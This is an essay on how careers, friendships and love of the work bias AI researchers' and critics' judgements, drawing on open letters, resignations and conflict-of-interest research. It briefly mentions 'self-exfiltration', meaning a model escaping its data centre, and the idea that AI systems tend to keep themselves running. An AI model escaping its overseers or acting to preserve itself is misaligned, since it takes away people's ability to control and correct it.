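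*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the industry influences AI law and oversight. The dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The researchers also found large political donations and former policymakers who went on to work for AI companies. These findings are little help in judging how common cultural capture is, because it can happen through social contact, such as dinners, that usually leaves no record.

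### Learning the language

Access can also change the person who gets it. Carol Cohn (1987) describes how this happened to her in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*. In 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a summer workshop on nuclear strategy. The lecturers were civilian experts who moved in and out of government and worked out how to deter or fight a nuclear war. She was appalled by how calmly they discussed it, but she liked many of them, and she stayed at their university centre for a year to find out how they could think that way.

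Cohn first had to learn their vocabulary. They spoke of "clean bombs", which release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation, and of "collateral damage", which meant dead people. She was surprised to find the language fun. The words were quick and racy, and using them made her feel in the know. Lecturers kept mentioning what they had told Kennedy or what Kissinger had said, and at lunch she could sit beside a prominent political figure and hear Washington gossip.

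The more she joined in the strategists' conversations, the less nuclear war frightened her. She gives three reasons. Decoding the acronyms distracted her from the weapons themselves. Mastering the words made her feel that the weapons were under control. The language also reflected the point of view of those who might use the weapons, so a strategist could discuss how a nuclear explosion would damage military communications but had no terms for describing a burned child.

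She then tried asking her questions in plain English. However well informed her questions were, the men responded as if she were ignorant or simpleminded. She hated being patronised, so she soon stopped. To be taken seriously, she had to use a language in which some of her opinions were hard to express, though nobody had asked her to give any of them up.

Her account shows how someone can lose a sense of urgency without hearing any argument against it. But it is one person's account of herself, and she already thought nuclear strategy destructive when she arrived. Feeling less afraid of a war also isn't the same as thinking it less likely, and learning the language didn't stop her from publishing a fierce criticism of the people she had studied.

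The AI field has similar vocabulary. A safety researcher at a frontier company has explained that staff can say "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from the data centre, because journalists find jargon harder to turn into a hostile headline. Colleagues understand the warning, but most of the public doesn't notice it. Among critics, calling language models "stochastic parrots" earns approval from other sceptics and makes it easy not to ask what the newest model can do.

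### The argument for staying in the room

Suppose the hypothetical safety researcher now thinks that her company is moving too fast. She says so in meetings, but not in interviews. When a friend asks why she stays, she gives an argument that officials, advisers and moderate campaigners also use:

1. A small number of people make the decisions that matter most.
2. Someone who is present can influence those people.
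3. To remain present, she has to show restraint in public.
4. Her influence does more good than her restraint does harm.

The conclusion is that she should stay and be careful about what she says. Each premise could be true, and the conclusion also lets her keep her job, her standing and the interesting meetings.

The first premise has good support. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, published in early 2025, a venture capitalist who invests in AI reports an expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that this number has since grown. He also says that a single employee may be unable to stop a release, because a company's leaders control the budget. If so, our researcher may well work in the same building as the few people who decide, but not be one of them or have much contact with them.

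The second premise is harder to check. His most striking example of influence is from November 2023, when OpenAI staff threatened to leave en masse after the board fired Sam Altman, which helped to bring Altman back. Staff had power then because they were prepared to leave. He also says that some people have resigned from AI companies after finding they couldn't affect the company's direction. These cases show that working at a company sometimes isn't enough to influence it, but they leave out people who stayed because they did have influence. If Kwak is right about regulators, a researcher who spends years among executives may also move towards their view more than they move towards hers.

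A defender of the argument can fairly reply that different people in a company make different decisions. The researcher may have no effect on the release date but still persuade the engineers who train the model to use a safer technique. Those engineers have probably never met the press officers who decide whether she may give interviews. The reply is sound if she can name the safer technique.

The safety researcher who explained the jargon also said that large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them to avoid embarrassing headlines, and that they often ask for the right to edit podcasts. He thought an employee who said on air that the whole race was insane would probably lose permission to give interviews but keep the job. In his view, only repeated appearances against instructions would likely get someone fired.

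In October 2025 a lawyer at Encode, a small group that had campaigned for an AI safety law in California, said that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena. Joshua Achiam, who led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote on social media that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He kept his job. In February 2026 the company disbanded his small team and made him chief futurist, which it described as a routine change. No public evidence connects the change with his post. This is only one case, and a less senior employee might have fared worse, but it suggests that people may overestimate how quiet they have to be.

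Access is easier to lose in other settings. In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. The company publicly refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Anthropic still had influence after losing that access. Sun told 80,000 Hours that the dispute, together with Anthropic's Mythos model, had made many policy experts much more worried about existential risk. She may be wrong about the cause, but arguments for keeping access tend to omit what a public break can achieve.

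The fourth premise compares a benefit that the researcher can see with a harm that mostly falls on strangers. People who hear a safety researcher talk cheerfully about her methods may conclude that the experts have things under control. The researcher who described the press rules accepted that listeners could draw false conclusions from his interviews, but he thought the risk was worth taking because interviews were a small part of his impact. A critic answered that the researchers' apparent approval matters a great deal, because companies justify the race by pointing to their alignment research.

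They could both be right, because the harm done by silence depends on how many people are silent. Suppose 100 safety researchers each have access worth 2 units of good, and would lose it by speaking out. One who speaks out alone improves public understanding by only 1 unit, because the company can call her an exception, so she does more good by staying quiet. If all 100 spoke out together, nobody could call them exceptions, and each might contribute 5 units. They would give up 200 units of access and gain 500 units of understanding, so the group does worse when each researcher correctly decides to stay quiet.

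With different numbers, staying silent would be the better choice. The defender doubted that even a mass resignation would achieve much, because companies could present ordinary work on making products follow instructions as alignment research, and policymakers might not see the difference. The example shows only that a researcher can't settle the fourth premise by thinking about her own case alone.

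Suppose the researcher thinks she can object publicly only once before she loses her access, so she saves the objection for the decision where it matters most. If each new model is more dangerous than the last, the next release will always seem a better occasion than this one, and she could keep waiting in good faith and never object.

Forecasts would help her find out whether the argument is failing. Before each major decision, she could write down what she hopes to change and how likely it is with and without her. For example, she might think there is a 40% chance that the company will let her team delay a release if she argues for it, and a 10% chance if she doesn't. A single failure would prove little. But if she made ten such forecasts about separate decisions, the chance of all ten failing would be about 0.6% if her 40% estimates were right, and 35% if her presence made no difference.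 Successes would need checking too, because the company might have made the same decisions anyway. She could ask a well-informed outsider to estimate how likely each change would be without her.

For the fourth premise, she could name the event that would make her speak publicly, such as the release of a model before her team finishes testing it. If the event happens and she finds a new reason to wait, she is no longer acting on the argument. A campaigner who says public pressure achieves more than private persuasion should also predict what the pressure will change, and by when, because she has status to lose if it changes nothing.

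### The OpenAI founders on power

Some people in AI want to make the decisions themselves. Emails from 2017, made public in 2024 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show the organisation's founders asking one another why they wanted control. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and the founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company that could raise more money. Musk wanted control of the company at first, but said this would change quickly.

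On 20 September Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most things people can. Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiation had shown that it was extremely important to him. Sutskever told Altman that he and Brockman didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and that Altman's stated reasons had changed. He asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it was connected with his political goals. He also admitted that he and Brockman had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. Musk replied that he had had enough and wouldn't keep funding what might turn out to be their startup.

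The emails don't establish what Musk or Altman wanted. Sutskever was a party to the negotiation and had his own interest in the result. The emails became public because of a legal fight, which isn't a neutral way of selecting documents. The only motive a founder states in them as his own is the financial one that Sutskever admitted for himself and Brockman.

They are more useful for the reasoning they record. According to Sutskever, Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create a dictatorship with AI, and Sutskever and Brockman shared the fear. Sutskever pointed out that if this was a reason to keep control away from Hassabis, it was equally a reason not to give it to Musk. He argued for a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, whatever their intentions.

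His proposal suggests a test for anyone who says they want power only to make AI safe. Would they be nearly as content if someone equally able, with the same aims, held the power instead, or if nobody held that much of it? A small preference for oneself is reasonable, because people know their own intentions better than anyone else's, though a rival can say the same. The test also works for access. If our researcher would be disappointed that an equally persuasive colleague with the same views was taking her place in the release meetings, she values being there partly for reasons other than its effect on the company.

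## Whether the stake explains the belief

A researcher can ask herself whether she would mind an equally good colleague taking her place in the release meetings, but onlookers can't see her answer. They see only that most people who do frontier work seem to think it does good, and that this belief suits them. These people may hold the belief because it suits them, but two other explanations also fit what onlookers see.

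### Stake, selection and inside knowledge

A researcher may have taken the job with an open mind, come to love it, and then become less critical of the arguments for staying. In that case, the stake biased her belief. But she may instead have applied because she already thought that frontier work helps. This is selection, in which people who already hold a view choose, or are chosen for, jobs that fit it. Or the job may have taught her something. Someone who has watched her company hold back a model over a failed test has evidence that the company's critics lack.

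There is a similar puzzle in philosophy, where most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God but most other philosophers don't. This could be because the specialists know good arguments that their colleagues have never read, because believers are more likely to take up the subject, or because people cling to a faith on which they have built a career. The difference in belief alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

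Selection can produce a large gap in belief between a company's employees and outsiders without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people believe that frontier work makes AI safer and 100 doubt it, and a company hires 60 of the believers and 10 of the doubters. Believers then make up 60 of its 70 employees (86%) and 40 of the 130 people outside (31%), a gap of 55 percentage points.

The gap can persist even if the job makes people doubt. If 20 of the 60 believers lose faith in the work and resign, the company is left with 50 employees, of whom 40 believe (80%), compared with 40 of the 150 people outside (27%). Everyone who changed their mind became more doubtful, but a survey would still show that employees are far more likely to believe than outsiders.

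Even if selection explains why believers work at AI companies, the stake may still have shaped their beliefs. A student who fell in love with large models at 19 may have believed in their benefits by 22 partly because she wanted to build them. If someone first records her opinion on the day she joins the company, the belief will seem to have led to the job, even though her wish for the job had already shaped the belief.

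### Observations that would separate them

The writer who gave the opera example also suggested ways to distinguish what insiders know from what they merely believe. One is to check their past forecasts on related questions that have since been resolved. If working at a frontier company gives people special insight, those forecasts should be more accurate than the forecasts of well-informed outsiders.

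Some insiders say that AI progress keeps surprising them. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the signatures and comments on an open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that progress had repeatedly surprised her over the past few years, no matter how often she revised her predictions. Outsiders may have been even more surprised, so these comments don't show that insiders forecast badly.

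Even a good record of predicting capabilities might not help much with strategy. An engineer can know roughly what the next model will do and have no idea whether her company makes its rivals more careful. It would be more useful to ask insiders and outsiders to predict whether a rival will copy a given safety practice within a year, or whether a company will keep a promise once doing so becomes expensive, and score both groups' answers.

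The direction in which people change their minds is also informative. If most of the 10 doubters who joined in the example come to share the belief, that counts against selection, but they may have learned something or may simply have come to like their jobs. An outside auditor who sees as much of the company but doesn't want to work there would help to separate these two explanations. If the auditor is also persuaded, inside knowledge is the more likely one. An employee who leaves because her husband finds work in another city would also help. She keeps what she learned but loses much of her stake, so if her belief fades within a year, it probably depended on the job. A steady drift of the most careful thinkers in one direction is better evidence than a drift of everyone else.

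It might also matter whether researchers came to love machine learning before or after they heard the arguments about catastrophe. If both groups now know the same things but those who loved the work first are much more likely to call it beneficial, something other than knowledge is affecting at least one group. It could be either group, since people who heard the arguments first may have been anxious to begin with, or may have friends who share their fear.

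Records of what employees believed before and after joining would be the most useful. Suppose a poll three years later finds that 65 of the company's original 70 employees believe, or 93%. The gap with outsiders has grown to 62 points, but only 7 of those arose after people joined, so the job can't have caused more than 7, whether through its pleasures or what it teaches. A company could go further and compare applicants it only just hired with those it only just rejected, since the two groups would have started with similar views. This comparison would still be imperfect, because the rejected applicants might turn against the company out of disappointment. Nobody seems to have published such records for frontier companies.

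### Surveys of AI researchers

Existing surveys mostly cover how dangerous people think AI is. In an early 2021 survey of people working on long-term questions about AI at organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their users intended. In mid-2022, 48% of surveyed researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

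The difference can't be attributed to employers, because the two surveys used different questions and the 2021 survey mixed company staff with people at non-profits who had chosen the subject because it worried them. Only about 17% of those invited answered the 2022 survey. Some critics doubt that most machine-learning researchers have a settled probability of catastrophe, rather than a number they come up with when surveyed.

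Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may read more about them, and a single survey can't show which.

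A bigger problem with using any of these surveys to find out whether jobs influence beliefs is that people at frontier companies can think AI extremely dangerous and still have a reason to stay, so the convenient belief need not be that AI is safe. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* includes an account of this reasoning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. On that view, the greater the danger, the more the world needs a careful company at the frontier. A survey would have to ask respondents whether their own employer makes things better, and whether they thought so before joining.

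### A letter that more than 1,100 employees signed

People can say anything in a survey, so it helps to look at what they do when their interests conflict with their stated beliefs. On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" that progress. On the day of publication, akrolsmir's copy of the letter had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

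The signatures are weaker evidence against the stake explanation than they first appear. The signers would have less work, or at least less exciting work, if the frontier slowed down, but signing committed them to very little. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told her that they don't want a pause. A coordinated slowdown would also bind their employers' rivals, so no company would have to fall behind.

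Signing didn't take much courage at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the effort, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". An employer also can't easily single out any one of more than a thousand signatories.

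The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed the letter by that evening. These figures are the closest thing to a recent breakdown of opinion by employer, but they are poor evidence of what employees think. Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn, and he seems to have compared signers from all of Google with a headcount for DeepMind alone, which would make the DeepMind figure too high. Anthropic staff may have signed at a higher rate because they worry more, because their boss had signed, or because the organisers knew more of them.

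Signing had social rewards for some people and social costs for others. Named signers appeared on a list with several chief scientists. An OpenAI employee known on social media as Roon said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers decided it was "cooler" to use his pseudonym. Another OpenAI signer acknowledged that not everyone would approve of her signing, particularly her accelerationist followers. Nearly a quarter of first-day signers were anonymous. They can hardly have signed for public esteem, though anonymity also protected them from most of the possible social costs.

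The bigger weakness is that people with very different views could sign the letter. The Decoder noted that the signatories don't agree. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, an Anthropic employee wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. An OpenAI employee wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development in the near future. A Google employee worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely, which is closer to a statement against interest. Thezvi, who admired the letter, considered its vagueness deliberate and necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the danger. He compared its opening to engineers saying that their bridge could make commutes dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed".

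Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned. Amodei is on the same list, so a signature evidently doesn't show whether the signer thinks working at a frontier company does good.

An earlier letter put employees more directly at odds with their employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged them to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down, so the signers were asking their employers to give up something the companies seemed to want. But the signers objected to particular uses of the models and took no position on whether anyone should build them.

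### Resigning in public

Coxon gave up more than the signers did. He had spent about three years at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

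He also gained things that people value apart from money. His announcement had over 115 million views within about a day. He was due to testify to the New York City Council in October at the request of its speaker, alongside representatives of the companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A pretraining researcher who kept his job would probably not have been invited. He also had a community to go to when he left. Before he resigned, he met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague, who told him that quitting was right.

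But a reward can motivate someone only if they expect it, and Coxon had little reason to expect so much attention. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023 without comparable reach. Coxon says that the reaction surprised him, and that he decided to leave before he realised a public resignation could be useful. If so, attention can't explain why he gave up his job, though it might explain why he announced it. This is his own later account, and nobody else can confirm the order of his thoughts.

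He did keep his shares in OpenAI, and a slowdown would presumably lower their value, so his warnings went against his financial interest. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he called the shares "blood money" at a talk in November but said he liked money. People ridiculed him on social media, and a few days later he promised to give the full value to AI safety organisations. The timing doesn't prove that the ridicule changed his mind, but the ridicule does show that a person who has left a company can still lose public approval.

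A public resignation is better evidence of doubt about the work than a signature on a letter, because people who think their work does good seldom resign over its dangers. Suppose a company has 600 employees who believe in the work and 100 who doubt it, and 240 believers and 50 doubters sign a letter. Doubters make up 14% of the staff and 17% of the signers, so a signature is almost no evidence of doubt. Now suppose that 20 doubters resign in protest, and so do 6 believers who have quarrelled with a manager or would enjoy the attention. Doubters make up 77% of those who resign.

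Coxon's resignation is therefore good evidence that he meant what he said. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, since he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected mainly because he expected competition to force the company to cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed. Inside knowledge evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion about working there. This doesn't refute the knowledge explanation, because the two had different jobs and may have known different things.

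Mills mentions other researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety, presumably after their stock had vested. Like other public reversals, these cases don't show how often people change their minds.

### The stakes on each side

Company researchers are easy to suspect of this because their beliefs so visibly match their jobs, but other groups have stakes too. The table lists stakes that tend to come with each position and does not explain why any particular person believes what they do.

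| Group | Non-financial stakes | Conclusion they favour | What might pull the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | Work on unreleased models, colleagues, a say in releases | A careful company at the frontier makes AI safer | Admiration for those who speak out or resign |
| Pause advocates | Friends in the movement, years of campaigning, famous allies | The danger is extreme and only a halt will do | Access to officials and companies that prefer milder proposals |
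| Sceptics | A published position, a reputation for seeing through hype | Progress and danger are both exaggerated | Attention for a dramatic change of mind |
| Funders | Pride in past grants, friendships with the people they fund | The problems they chose are the important ones | Credit for spotting a neglected problem first |
| Officials | Laws or institutes they helped to create, closeness to ministers | Their rules work and deserve more support | Good relations with industry leaders who want fewer rules |

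Public documents show some of these stakes. The Center for AI Safety describes a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which over 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Signing puts a person in prestigious company that is unpleasant to leave. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators say they are behind the "three strongest" state laws on frontier AI safety, so they have an obvious stake in believing that those laws do a lot. Yet in the same letter they call coordinated pacing by the companies probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, which gives little credit to their own work.

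### Why a motive doesn't settle the argument

A motive doesn't refute a claim that other people can check. If a company researcher who loves working on large models says some dangerous behaviour appears only in them, a critic can look for it in small ones.

Motives matter more when listeners have to rely on a speaker's judgement. Suppose they think frontier work is equally likely to help or harm. If it helps, there is a 90% chance that the speaker will say so. If it harms, there is still a 60% chance that she will say it helps, because she would like that to be true. When she says it helps, they should raise their estimate that it does from 50% to 60%. If a campaigner with an equal bias in the other direction then says it harms, and the two reached their opinions independently, the estimate goes back to 50%. The listeners know no more than they did at the start, even if each side correctly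 accuses the other of bias.

In practice, the accusations seldom cancel out so neatly, because people notice their opponents' stakes more readily than their own. Thezvi writes that some opponents dismissed the employees' letter as a product of profit-seeking or delusion. The signers could as easily have suspected those opponents of enjoying their reputation as friends of progress. Someone who ignores everyone with a stake in the opposite conclusion will end up listening mainly to people who agree with her, and they have stakes too.

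An accusation of bias is useful when it distinguishes between people, for example if one has much more to lose than the other or has made a prediction that failed. Knowing someone's stake is also useful when they speak against it. In the example, the researcher has only a 10% chance of saying that frontier work does harm if it actually helps, and a 40% chance if it does harm. If she says so, the probability that it helps should fall from 50% to 20%, a much bigger shift than her reassurance produced. But if the prospect of applause makes her twice as likely to denounce work that actually helps, the probability should fall only to 33%.

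## Why these stakes are harder to disclose than money

Listeners can make corrections like these only if they know what a speaker stands to gain or lose. If the stake is money, they can usually learn this from a disclosure form. A researcher who declares 4,000 shares in her employer gives readers a fact that somebody could check and a fair idea of which way it might bias her. If she declares that she loves her work, most readers will probably think better of her without considering how that might bias her.

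### A shareholding compared with love of the work

| Question | A shareholding | Love of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes, in money | Only roughly, for example by the pay she would give up to keep the job |
| Can others check it? | Yes, from company or brokers' records | Hardly, because they have little to go on except her word |
| Does she see it herself? | Yes, she knows what she owns | Partly, but she may mistake enjoying the work for a judgement that it matters |
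| Can she name it without intrusion? | Mostly, though many people dislike discussing their wealth | Yes, but the friendships that come with it involve other people's private lives |
| Can a reader tell it apart from competence? | Yes, because she could sell the shares and know just as much | Barely, because she learned the field in the same years in which she came to love it |
| Does declaring it set her apart? | Yes, if other experts own none | Hardly, because most of her colleagues could declare the same |

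Money is easier to disclose on every row except the one about intrusion, but sometimes by less than it seems. The number of shares someone owns measures the stake, not its effect on their judgement. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, point out that even small gifts can have a large effect on doctors' decisions, so a dollar amount is a poor guide to how much a conflict matters. They add that a one-line financial declaration can be as hard to interpret as a non-financial one. If a doctor "receives funding" from a company, she may be earning thousands in personal fees, or the company may be paying her department. Similarly, the June 2026 review by Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues declares that one author has "financial support from or interest in" a group called Doctors without sponsors, and a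 reader can't tell whether the author has a financial tie to the group or supports its cause.

Owning shares doesn't always distinguish people, either. At a frontier company that pays most of its staff partly in shares, owning some is as ordinary as enjoying the work, and the hypothetical safety researcher is unusual because she owns none.

Outsiders can check some non-financial stakes quite easily, because campaign memberships, published positions and signatures on open letters are public. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* reports that the journal publisher Sage retracted three articles on abortion partly because several authors had ties to anti-abortion organisations but had declared no conflict. Reviewers also found serious errors in the articles. Friendship and love of the work leave fewer records. Stern's comparison of job offers put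 a price on scientific freedom, but that price was an average across many biologists and can't show what one researcher would pay.

The stakes that come with competence are the hardest to avoid. The literature review notes that people who have spent longest in a field tend to have the firmest views and the most friends in it. A panel without such interests would probably know very little about the subject.

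### What medicine asks researchers to declare

Medical researchers have been asked about conflicts of interest for decades, but general requests for non-financial interests seem to produce few disclosures. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues cite a study of 200 clinical trials in which financial interests were disclosed for 57% and non-financial ones for 4%. They suggest that financial interests may be more common, or that researchers under-report non-financial interests because they aren't aware of them and have no tradition of declaring them.

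The second explanation must account for much of the gap, because the review says that all professionals have intellectual, professional and personal interests. The 4% is the share of trials whose authors thought of such an interest and chose to report it, which may differ even from the share whose authors had interests strong enough to matter.

Journals don't make non-financial stakes easy to disclose. In studies published between 2016 and 2021, only about half of medical journals required authors to disclose non-financial interests. The most widely used disclosure form, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, has twelve items on financial interests and one on "Other financial or non-financial interests". It doesn't specify which non-financial interests to include, so an author who wants to declare a long friendship with the inventor of a treatment has to work out for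 herself that it belongs there.

Non-financial disclosures were more common in World Health Organization guidelines, appearing in 35 of 176 (20%). The organisation may ask better questions, but many people also work on each guideline, which makes it more likely that at least one will declare something.

Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues warn that people required to reveal sensitive facts may omit them, censor themselves or decline to take part. They describe a partial solution from a Danish debate on male circumcision, where one contributor argued that authors could state their position, for example that parents have a right to decide, without naming their religion. AI researchers could also disclose a stake without giving all the personal details behind it. Open Philanthropy published facts about several people's private lives when it disclosed who shared a house with whom and who was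 engaged to whose sister. A researcher could instead write that most of her close friends work for the company concerned, which would tell readers nearly as much about what might sway her judgement without naming anyone.

### Whether these interests are conflicts at all

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a case about a lifelong smoker. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the other side's experts had worked for free. The judge still considered the unpaid experts more biased, because they had dedicated their careers to their research.

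Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, begin with this case as an example of what can go wrong. They don't deny that beliefs, training and ambition influence research. But they think most such interests are part of being a scientist, and they reserve "conflict of interest" for something narrower. Three of their tests matter most here:

1. A person could, at least in theory, get rid of the interest. A scientist can sell shares but can't undo her training. If the only solution is for her to step out of the decision, it isn't a conflict.
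2. The interest pushes in a consistent direction. Research sponsored by a company tends to favour the company, but a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a debate.
3. The effect can spread well beyond one person. A tobacco company could pay for a whole body of research on second-hand smoke.

On these tests, personal relationships can still create conflicts, as when a scientist reviews her husband's grant application. Love of research and loyalty to a theory mostly don't count. Bero and Grundy worry that if everything counts as a conflict, conflicts will look so common that nobody tries to prevent them, and that attention will move away from money, where the evidence of bias is strongest.

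They also worry about who gets excluded, and cite an analysis of experts who had to step down from US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees because of "intellectual" conflicts. Every such case ended in a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had to step down for supporting a product. This suggests that the committees applied the rule to only one side, though it doesn't show that the missing experts would have changed the decisions.

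*Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand* (Grundy, Mayes and colleagues, 2020) found similar complaints in a study that drew on interviews with 16 people and an analysis of 20 policies and 99 articles. Some interviewees said that they or their colleagues had lost places on committees after criticising industry or professional bodies, even though they had openly declared their published views. One protested that he had published data in support of his position. In another case, a member of the US Preventive Services Task Force declared "strongly held beliefs related to prostate cancer" and took no part in its work on the disease. The public declaration didn't include what the beliefs were, so readers couldn't tell in which direction they might have influenced the member's judgement.

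The study interviewed 16 people who had all written about the subject, so it can't show how often critics lose their places. But it explains how a neutral-looking rule could exclude them. People notice beliefs that differ from the norm, and nobody in the study suggested that researchers who strongly adhere to Western medicine should declare it. An AI advisory panel could easily ask a campaigner to declare that she wants a pause, and never think to ask an engineer to declare his belief that progress is good.

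Wiersma and colleagues reject most of this. They see no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts and few practical differences. The two often occur together, as when a drug company recruits an eminent doctor with both fees and recognition. They say the fear that attention will drift away from money rests on "anxiety rather than evidence", and that considering both kinds might just as easily make people keener to manage them. They offer no measurements of this themselves. If committees have treated some people unfairly, they argue, the remedy is to treat everyone alike, and an organisation can keep sensitive declarations confidential.

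Their most serious example of harm is the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to learn what the disease would do to them. Few of the people responsible stood to make much money. Curiosity can't have been the whole explanation, because the researchers would hardly have done this to wealthy white patients. But the case makes it difficult to say that only financial motives lead to serious harm.

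Wiersma and colleagues seem to have the better argument about the definition, because a stake can still put someone's judgement at risk when she is unable to give it up. It is also often possible to predict which way a non-financial stake will push someone once one knows her job. If a minister asks the researcher without equity whether frontier training should stop, her love of the work inclines her to say no. The effect of her wish for status is harder to predict, as Bero and Grundy would expect, because she could win admiration by defending the company or by denouncing it.

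Bero and Grundy's warning about exclusion is persuasive, and it helps to distinguish beliefs from stakes. If a campaigner believes AI is dangerous, her stake is what she would lose by giving up that belief, such as her friends in the movement, and not the belief itself. A rule about beliefs will also cover critics who have merely read the evidence and reached a conclusion. If the rule were instead about what people would lose by changing their minds, it would have to apply to the engineer too.

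The number of publications on each side doesn't settle the dispute. Of the 206 publications in the literature review, 198 treated non-financial interests as conflicts of interest and seven did not. But 45% of the publications were editorials, letters and other opinion pieces, and people who think the concept is empty have less reason to write about it. Bero and Grundy also want scientists to be open about their interests. They recommend reflexivity, a social science practice in which researchers describe who they are and how that might affect their work. The 2020 interview study follows this advice. Its authors declare no conflicts of interest, but they report in the methods section that two of them advise on conflict-of-interest policy and two help to develop guidelines.

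### Why the holder may not see the stake

On a disclosure form, a researcher can report only what she notices. In three surveys in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), participants rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, classmates in a seminar or other travellers at an airport. Some then read a description of how the tendency to see oneself as better than average could have affected their answers. They still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

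The final study in *The bias blind spot* is harder to dismiss by saying that some participants really were less biased than average. People explained their own performance on a test and looked at a peer's explanation of theirs. Both explanations tended to be self-serving, but participants recognised the bias in their peer's and thought their own was free of it.

Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons for the blind spot, apart from the general wish to think well of oneself. People look for bias by examining their own thoughts, but bias tends to operate unconsciously. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so anyone who sees it differently must be biased. Our researcher could look for the thought "I believe this because I enjoy my job" and honestly report that she had never had it. She might still find the bias in a campaigner's article obvious.

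A researcher may be no better at noticing how shares in a company affect her judgement than how friendships there do. But she can correctly say on a form whether she owns shares, even if she believes they have no effect on her. The usual non-financial question, whether she has any other interests that might affect her judgement, depends on self-examination that people do badly. It would be better to ask how many of her close friends work for the company, or what she has said in public about the matter, because she can answer those questions correctly without judging whether any of it affects her.

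### How disclosure can make advice worse

Even if a researcher sees her stake and declares it, her listeners may end up worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. An adviser with a better view of the jar advised each of them, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. Their listeners discounted the advice, but generally by too little.

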